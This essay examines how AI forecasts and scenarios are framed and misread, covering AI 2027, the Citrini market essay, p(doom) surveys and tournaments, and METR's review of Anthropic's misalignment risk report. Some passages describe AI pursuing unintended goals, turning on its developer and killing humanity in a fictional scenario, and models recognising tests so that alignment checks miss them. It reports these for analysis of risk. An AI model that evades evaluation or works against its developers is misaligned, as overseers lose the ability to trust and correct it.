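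The effect has limits. In Carroll's other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a former champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. Fans may have a firm idea of a normal record that imagination does little to change, but readers of AI scenarios have no comparable record to draw on.

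The best evidence about people who make real decisions comes from three workshops on American transport infrastructure. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, gave executives and public planners one scenario each, assigned at random within each type of employer. Before and after working with their scenario, the experts said which investments the region should make over the next 30 years.

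At one workshop at a US port, 71% of the judgments changed. Among the changed judgments, 63% became more favourable when the investment looked useful in the expert's scenario, compared with 47% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the rest of the group on average.

The experts' recommendations for an unknown future therefore depended partly on which scenario they had been given. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful in their scenario, and people like to be consistent. Phadnis and colleagues also didn't ask how likely the experts thought the scenarios were. An expert might favour a new rail line after reading about a freight boom without believing the boom was coming.

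### Several scenarios, and the one in the middle

Giving people more than one scenario is the obvious remedy, but experiments on scenario planning have had mixed results. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues note that contemplating several futures can lower people's confidence, and that people seldom look for evidence against their favoured prediction unless prompted. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. But in a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Only the 1996 study had a control group, so the rise in confidence is the better supported result, though the students in it knew little about what they were forecasting.

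Phadnis and colleagues found almost no change in the port experts' average confidence, which was 81.1% before they saw the scenarios and 81.4% after they had seen them all, even though 69% of individual judgments had changed. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of those changes came from learning and how many from people answering the same questionnaire differently on another day.

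Seeing several scenarios did affect which kind of plan experts preferred. At a federal transport agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Planners would want such a shift, though the questionnaire may have encouraged it by pointing out which options were flexible. Seeing several scenarios seems to be a more reliable way to get people to hedge than to make them doubt their forecasts.

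Readers offered three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress may take the moderate one for the sensible forecast, just as shoppers offered three versions of a product tend to avoid the cheapest and the most expensive. A writer can therefore raise the apparent forecast without any new evidence, by making the rapid scenario more extreme and moving the moderate one up to stay halfway.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave moderate progress the largest average weight, 47.4%. They may have believed it was that likely, or they may have favored it because it was the middle option. Splitting the moderate scenario in two for half of the respondents could test this. If the weights reflect beliefs, the weights on the two parts should add up to about 47%.

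A set made by crossing two uncertainties, like the World Economic Forum's or the one the transport workshops drew on, has four scenarios and no middle one. Readers can still pick a favourite, but the layout doesn't suggest which.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells the story of AI's next few years in dated instalments. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, AI automates programming in early 2027 and speeds up its own development. Later that year, signs appear that the leading company's AI is working against it, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story splits at that vote. In the "race" ending, AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027, and AI systems with goals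 of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down long enough to build AI that does what people want.

Unlike most scenario writers, the team aimed for "predictive accuracy" and called the story their "best guess", while noting that it showed one of many possible futures. On launch day, *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the others had later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

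The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each year after that. The most likely year, or *mode*, is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 25%. Someone who hears "2027 is the most likely year" can easily take it to mean "AGI will probably arrive in 2027", when the forecaster thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

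A story made up of the most likely events doesn't describe a likely future either. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, explained why in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, then in any given month it probably won't happen. A story that always follows the most likely course will therefore never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 52%.

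The team doubted some of the story's most memorable details. They had to give the AI specific goals, and Lifland recalls thinking that the ones they chose had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. He puts the chance that a hostile AI in control would kill everyone at under 50%, though many on the team put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. If the two details are independent, with chances of 15% and 50%, the chance that both are right is less than 8%, even if such an AI takes over.

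Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks. Lifland said the attention was mostly positive and near the top of what he had expected, but that the title made readers focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

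Two months later, several newspapers reported that the forecast had moved to a later date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply from the organisation Kokotajlo founded, lists errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others compared the old mode with a new median, or attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The correct comparison is between the old and new medians for the same milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

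| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, start of the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the dates had moved back, and the actual delay was two to four years. But in October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still gave two wrong dates for Kokotajlo's median, reporting that it had moved from 2027 to 2034 in January, a delay of seven years.

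By then the forecasts had been moving the other way, toward earlier dates, for months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It calculated that AI's contribution to that pace was five months ahead of the 2025 story. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

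Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. That is a reason to suspect that their distributions are too narrow, though it doesn't show that the new dates are too early.

These forecasts are also conditional. Since August, the team has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Yet the update's full title states without condition that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". The same post urges companies to pause. If they do, the explosion may not happen in 2027, and the title will look wrong even though the forecast was sound.

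### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay co-written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers, the workers stop spending, and the losses spread to lenders. US unemployment is 10.2%, within the range Amodei had warned of, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, reads "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction."

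The next day, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the article itself described a scenario. The newsletter writer Linas wrote in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read the essay on X, and that shares fell nearly 13% at IBM and 9% at KKR, an investment firm. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

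The essay may have partly caused Monday's selling, but fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year. The essay also appeared while US stock markets were closed, so Monday's prices reflected a whole weekend's news. A 13% fall in one large company's shares usually has a cause of its own, so blaming the essay for IBM's fall would require ruling out other news about the company. A better test would compare companies named in the essay with similar ones that it left out.

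Even a fall caused entirely by the essay wouldn't show that investors mistook it for a forecast. If the index would otherwise hold steady, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the probability of a 38% crash is enough to justify a 1% fall today. Investors who had never considered the scenario could reasonably adjust their estimates by that much. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to. We can't tell from prices alone whether investors sold for these reasons or because they misread the essay.

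Critics answered the essay as if it were a forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had "demolished" it with current economic data. Such data can show that the crisis is unlikely, which Citrini had not denied, but they are weaker evidence about whether spending would collapse if AI agents did replace office workers on that scale. Linas raised a stronger objection, which applies the conjunction rule to economics: the story requires both change at 10–12 times the pace of any historical precedent and the simultaneous failure of every force that might counteract it.

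### What a story offers that a percentage doesn't

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, and warned only against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A finance ministry told there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2027 knows roughly how much to worry, but not which tax would stop bringing in money or which lender would fail first. Citrini's essay proposed an answer to the question about lenders, and economists could dispute each step of its argument.

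Writers can also find out where their assumptions fail by writing a story. Lifland's team tried to write an ending in which humanity gains much more than a few months to make AI safe. They couldn't find political events that would plausibly allow it, so the hopeful ending depends on luck. This is only the judgement of a few people, but a single probability of disaster would not have shown it.

Dated details also let others check the forecast. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace described in the story. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% by August. The writers were grading their own forecast, but anyone can repeat the comparison, which the Dallas Fed's hypothetical lines don't allow. The story also attracted outside critics, who found faults in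 the numerical model published with it. Correcting those faults contributed to Lifland moving his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. That left most readers with one vivid future and nothing to compare it with, like the transport experts who were swayed by a single scenario.

### What disclaimers achieve

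In both AI cases, close readers saw the warnings, but headlines left them out. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* mentioned only in the body of the article that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected later dates. Invezz also left the warning about Citrini's scenario to the body of its article. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares Citrini's essay with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners although announcements identified it as drama. Media historians dispute how many people panicked, so the broadcast is a shaky precedent. But in both cases the format, a news bulletin for Welles and a retrospective memo for Citrini, made the disclaimer less effective.

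These cases can't show how often a disclaimer works, because a reader who heeds one doesn't write a misleading headline. But experiments on related kinds of explanation are discouraging. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument about Linda beside the mistaken one, 65% found the mistaken one more convincing. In Budescu and colleagues' study of IPCC sentences, a table of definitions one click away helped much less than numbers in the sentences themselves.

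Calling a scenario "not a prediction" also leaves out its probability, which readers most need to know. The writer either doesn't expect the scenario or declines to say, and readers must still decide whether to give it 1% or 30%. People who took SSP5-8.5 for the default future had also supplied the missing probability themselves. Alexander's "80th percentile" indicates how likely he thought his scenario was, but he put it in a blog post, while the scenario's own title was a year.

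A disclaimer leaves a record of what its writers claimed, which Kokotajlo's team could cite when newspapers accused them of changing their minds. But when the team's website originally displayed Lifland's dates, labeled as his, journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo anyway. The team then made Kokotajlo's dates the default, so that journalists who ignored the label would still attribute the dates correctly.

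## Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe range from 1 in 30 million to more than 20%. Part of that range comes from how researchers ask the question and average the answers. The rest is real disagreement, which evidence from the next few years may not settle. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction if it comes true, whereas anyone can check a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 at the end of that year.

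### What a probability means without a track record

A probability of AI catastrophe is a *degree of belief*. Forecasters can't check it against outcomes the way a meteorologist can count how often it rained on days given a 10% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe considers it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. To be consistent, that forecaster must also give at least a 10% chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe, and must value precautions accordingly.

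Forecasters often bet on their predictions, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, offered bonuses partly for predicting other participants' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who predicted those answers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is evidence about extinction risk only if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at judging the risk.

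Some forecasters break an AI catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave 65% to the first, that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and 40% to a later one, that misaligned systems would disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying all six probabilities gave about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

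Carlsmith noted two weaknesses of the method. A catastrophe could happen without satisfying all the premises, so the product is a lower bound. People also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. If ten premises should each get 99%, their product is 90%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 90% ends up at 35%.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

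Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe requires four independent steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are 16 equally likely combinations. In one, all four steps are at 90% and the risk is 66%. In eleven, at least two steps are at 10% and the risk is below 1%. The median risk is 0.8%, but the mean is 6.25%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that "means are misleading" for chains like this. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The world in the example is probably safe too. But a government that can't tell which of the 16 worlds it is in faces a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, and should use that number to decide how much to spend on precautions. The median is a better guide to what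 it would probably learn if it could investigate the steps.

Pooling different people's answers produces the same gap between median and mean. If five forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 11%. Without the last forecaster, the mean would be 1.5%. The mean is the right summary for someone who trusts all five equally, because it gives each forecast equal weight.

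Surveys contain careless answers, which can overstate a small probability by much more than they can understate it. If 98 people believe the risk is 0.1% and two misread the question and answer 50%, the mean is 1.1%, eleven times the estimate of everyone who understood the question, but the median is still 0.1%.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants made their own forecasts, superforecasters and experts discussed them separately, and then the two groups tried to persuade each other.

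| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause, by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, any cause, by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for others. Both findings suggest that much of the gap over AI comes from broader differences between the two groups, which may include how they treat small probabilities and dramatic outcomes in general.

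The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In addition, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion with money at stake. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for confirming evidence when the outcome is unlikely ever to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

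By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Large language models had scored much higher on three academic benchmarks than superforecasters or experts expected, and in July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that, across these four results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts 24.6%.

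The evidence that the experts are also right about extinction is weak. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and green technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

A better reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38% is out of date is that it depends on how likely they thought AGI was. Their estimate more than quadrupled, to over 1.5%, when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, so the unconditional 0.38% gives a lot of weight to futures without such AI. They also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If they now think AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, their conditional forecast implies that the overall figure should be about four times as high, even if their view of how dangerous AGI would be has not changed.

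### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They randomly gave respondents different versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What would cause the outcome | Mean | Median |
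|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so by the conjunction rule the last row can't be more probable than the first. Yet its median is twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A headline that gives 10% as the typical AI researcher's estimate is therefore no more accurate than one that gives 5%.

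The survey's dates for advanced AI were just as sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently moved the dates by 10 to 15 years. The surveyed researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The public's answers can change far more. For the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to give the risks as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused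 by AI, both more than half a million times lower than the earlier answers.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change affected the answers. People may treat 1% as the smallest number available when they answer in percentages, or they may choose a number similar in size to those in the examples they have just read about lightning and presidents. A test that showed the same events as percentages to some people and as odds to others could separate the two explanations.

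The lower figure, 1 in 15 million, is hard to defend, even though the people who gave it had more help with small numbers. An asteroid like Schneider's, with a chance of one in 100 million a year, has about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of hitting before 2100. If such an impact had even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, it alone would be a larger risk than these people gave for all causes together. Neither answer seems to reflect a settled opinion, so neither should be quoted as the public's estimate of AI risk.

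When the results came out, an employee of the institute argued, in a personal capacity, that experts and superforecasters should be less easily swayed by the question's format, since many had thought about the subject beforehand and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the tournament's participants for odds. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' answer by a factor one-thousandth as large as it did the public's, their 0.38% would still have become about 1 in 160,000.

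### The figures people quote in 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post on X, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people learned from the reaction that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of catastrophe, often as "p(doom)". The reported estimates were 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

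These estimates are individuals' opinions, and they don't all describe the same event. The compilation *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing them directly, because their definitions of doom, time periods and conditions differ. One researcher may mean extinction this century if development continues at full speed, and another may mean any permanent loss of human control, ever. The second could easily give the higher probability while being more optimistic about AI.

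Public alarm at a figure of 10% is understandable, but such estimates were already common among AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The public attention may also have changed who speaks up, since an employee who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to resign publicly over it.

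### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways of estimating them.

Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no past events similar enough to AI to count. In their view, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good a forecaster's judgement of rare events is. They argue that governments need better justification than such forecasts to impose burdens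 on people who disagree.

The last step in their reasoning about forecasters is strong, because accuracy scores barely distinguish between estimates of very small probabilities. If there were 50 unrelated dangers, each with a true chance of 0.1%, there would be a 95% chance that none of them occurred. In that case, a forecaster who gave each danger 1% and another who gave each 0.01% would both have almost perfect scores, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. The difficulty is greater because accuracy in the tournament did not correlate with views on extinction. It is also evident in a later project, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned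 group's was 20%. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their views closer together, but one of the best was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

The argument about past events is less conclusive. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects sets of events that an AI takeover would have seemed to belong to beforehand, and uses them to set a starting probability. Freitas Groff describes the work as rough and full of subjective choices, and the probability depends largely on which events are chosen. Still, this starting point is more useful than a number given without reasons, because others can dispute it event by event.

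The main reply is that governments can't avoid using a probability, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered this objection with the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Before the 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make its seals fail. They had no large trials to rely on, but managers still had to decide whether to launch. On the worldspiritsockpuppet blog, *how do we make uncertainty usable* points out that investors turn subjective guesses about whether a company will fail into an exact share price, which people take seriously. The comparison makes catastrophe forecasts look more reliable than they are, though, because investors lose money when they guess badly.

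How much the unreliability matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and a government values preventing each death at $1 million. A $50 billion testing programme that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.06%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both exceed that, so the programme would be worthwhile on either estimate. A halt to AI development that cost $20 trillion and removed the risk entirely would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2.5%, which is true on the experts' estimate but not the superforecasters'.

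Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about very expensive policies, and they favour measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their objection is weaker for cheap precautions. It would be somewhat stronger if 1 in 30 million were a serious estimate, because then even the testing programme would not be justified.

Another danger is that a large enough loss seems to justify any expense, however unlikely that loss is. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an impossibly large reward in return. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of the people giving the warning. This reduces the problem for AI but doesn't solve it, because well-informed people disagree about the risk.

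Analysts use the tournament's figures in policy work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses them to ask whether faster science is worth the danger. It calls them the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of future biological catastrophes, without claiming that they are correct. Because the groups disagreed, a reader can see whether the conclusion depends on which group's figures are used. This is better than picking one number, and it is possible only because the forecasters gave numbers.

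### How one scenario can contain most of the risk

Even a forecaster with a defensible overall probability should show where it comes from. Take an invented case. The scenario of rapid AI progress has a 14% chance, the average that economists gave in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Under rapid progress the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and otherwise it is 0.1%. The mixture formula gives

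0.14 × 5% + 0.86 × 0.1% = 0.70% + 0.09% ≈ 0.8%.

The rapid scenario probably won't happen, but it contributes 0.70 of the 0.79 percentage points of total risk, or nearly 90%. Studying the other scenarios more closely would barely improve the estimate. Cutting the risk in those scenarios from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the total only from 0.79% to 0.71%, while increasing the chance of rapid progress to 20% raises it to 1.1%.

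Variance is a misleading measure of how much scenarios matter to the risk of catastrophe. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the total variance is p(1 − p), and the between-scenario variance in this example is less than 4% of it. The between-scenario share was similarly small in the economists' growth forecasts, but here a small share doesn't mean that scenarios hardly matter, since knowing that progress will be rapid raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.8% to 5%. The share is small only because the catastrophe usually doesn't happen even in the rapid-progress scenario.

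*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so a very low estimate is reliable only if a mistake is also very unlikely. Its test case is the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Suppose the argument for a 0.1% risk outside the rapid scenario has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 5% if it did. The risk then becomes 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%, twice the original estimate. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of one in a billion would rise by a factor of a million.

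### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The IPCC reports dangers of this kind as *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*. It includes them, even when their probability is not well known, because they could do great harm to society and ecosystems.

Sea level shows how the category works. If emissions are very high, the sixth assessment gives a likely rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse. The assessment gives no probability for the 2 metres, but a city planning a flood barrier still learns how high the sea could rise and why that is uncertain. The IPCC also has high confidence that outcomes of this kind become more probable as the planet warms, so scientists can be sure what increases a risk without knowing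 how large it is.

Much the same may hold for loss of control over AI. Someone unsure whether its probability is 0.4% or 20% can still be fairly confident that the risk increases as AI becomes more capable, if nothing else changes. But "low-likelihood" is a doubtful label for this risk while people still dispute the likelihood. On the IPCC's scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", the experts' 3% is "very unlikely" and the concerned group's 20% is "unlikely".

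The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability for loss of control. It describes expert opinion as divided, with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others finding them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. This is similar to the IPCC's guidance for poorly understood processes, which is to report only the evidence and agreement. The approach accurately reflects the state of the science, but "divided" could describe a split between 1% and 3% or one between 0.1% and 20%. A government would respond to those splits very differently, and the surveys contain the information needed to distinguish them.

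### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, mostly in words rather than probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "low" in high-stakes settings, up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. These ratings don't show whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold.

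METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

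The two judgements are compatible because they are about different things. In the IPCC's terms, "low" is a likelihood for catastrophe, and "far from adequate" is a low confidence rating for the evidence that the models are aligned. The IPCC's rule is to rate causes and effects separately, so alignment and catastrophe would each get their own rating.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 30% chance of being dangerously misaligned. It then passes tests that would catch three in four misaligned models and never fail a sound one. The chance that it is misaligned falls to about 10%, which is within the IPCC's "very unlikely" range. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the chance that it has missed severe misalignment. If the tests would catch only one in four misaligned models, the chance falls only to 24%. Tests might catch so few because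 models recognise when they are being tested, which Anthropic lists as a possible limitation of its assessment.

If there is only a 1% chance that a misaligned model would be both able to cause a catastrophe and free to do so, the overall risk is about 0.1% with the good tests and 0.24% with the poor ones. Either could reasonably count as low, so METR can doubt the tests and still accept the rating. If a more capable model raised that 1% to 50%, the risk would be 5% or 12%. The quality of the tests would then matter much more, and the reason for the low rating would no longer hold.

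A risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities can quickly become outdated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to limit the risk with confidence even a few months ahead.

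If METR had followed the IPCC's rule of stating a likelihood only with high confidence, it would have had to leave out its best guess. Regulators would then have seen only the criticism, and some would have concluded that the models were probably dangerous.

The review is also much smaller than an IPCC assessment, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions didn't change during its review. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can follow METR's reasoning up to that point but have to take the rest on trust. METR had much more access for its November review, including to extensive non-public data,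 but Anthropic could redact any of that information from the published text.

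## A reporting format for AI forecasts

METR's reviewers gave a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's models and separately rated the evidence behind it as poor. Forecasters of growth, jobs and catastrophe could report their estimates the same way. The format proposed here has nine items, most of which take a line or two of text. Three existing approaches each cover part of it. Karger and colleagues keep unconditional forecasts apart from those that assume rapid AI progress, and the IPCC has rules for rating evidence. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) proposes a six-item "forecast packet" for predictions that give a date for an AI milestone.

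### The nine items

1. Label every number as conditional, unconditional or illustrative. An illustrative number shows what a story or a calculation implies, and its author doesn't offer it as a forecast. The label belongs in the same sentence as the number. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe what happened to a model by Acemoglu and two colleagues in which AI erodes humanity's shared knowledge, but only if people cut their own effort sharply once AI helps them. Within days, posts on social media were saying that AI would mathematically guarantee the destruction of human knowledge.

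2. Define each scenario by something people can observe on a fixed date, and say whether the scenarios cover every case. Nobody can check "AI transforms work", but anyone with the data can check whether AI completes more than 80% of a named set of jobs. The definition should also name the version of the test. Costa compared the results of seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. Seven systems are few, and the true ratio could be close to two, but at 2.3 a 32-fold gap on the old test becomes a 65-fold gap on the new one.

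3. Give the same quantiles in every scenario. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* charts the economists' forecasts of US labour force participation in 2050. The medians are 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate and 55.0% under rapid, but only the rapid line has a shaded band, from 45.5% to 61.0%. A reader could easily conclude that the other two futures are certain. The survey asked for only a median in those scenarios, so the chart's makers had no band to draw.

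4. Put the scenario weights on a separate line, with their author and date, or say why there are none. Readers who disagree can then swap in their own weights and keep the rest. Kallel and El Louadi describe three futures for shared knowledge and give none of them a probability, because nobody has measured how much effort people withdraw when AI improves. That is a good reason, since it tells readers which research would supply the weights.

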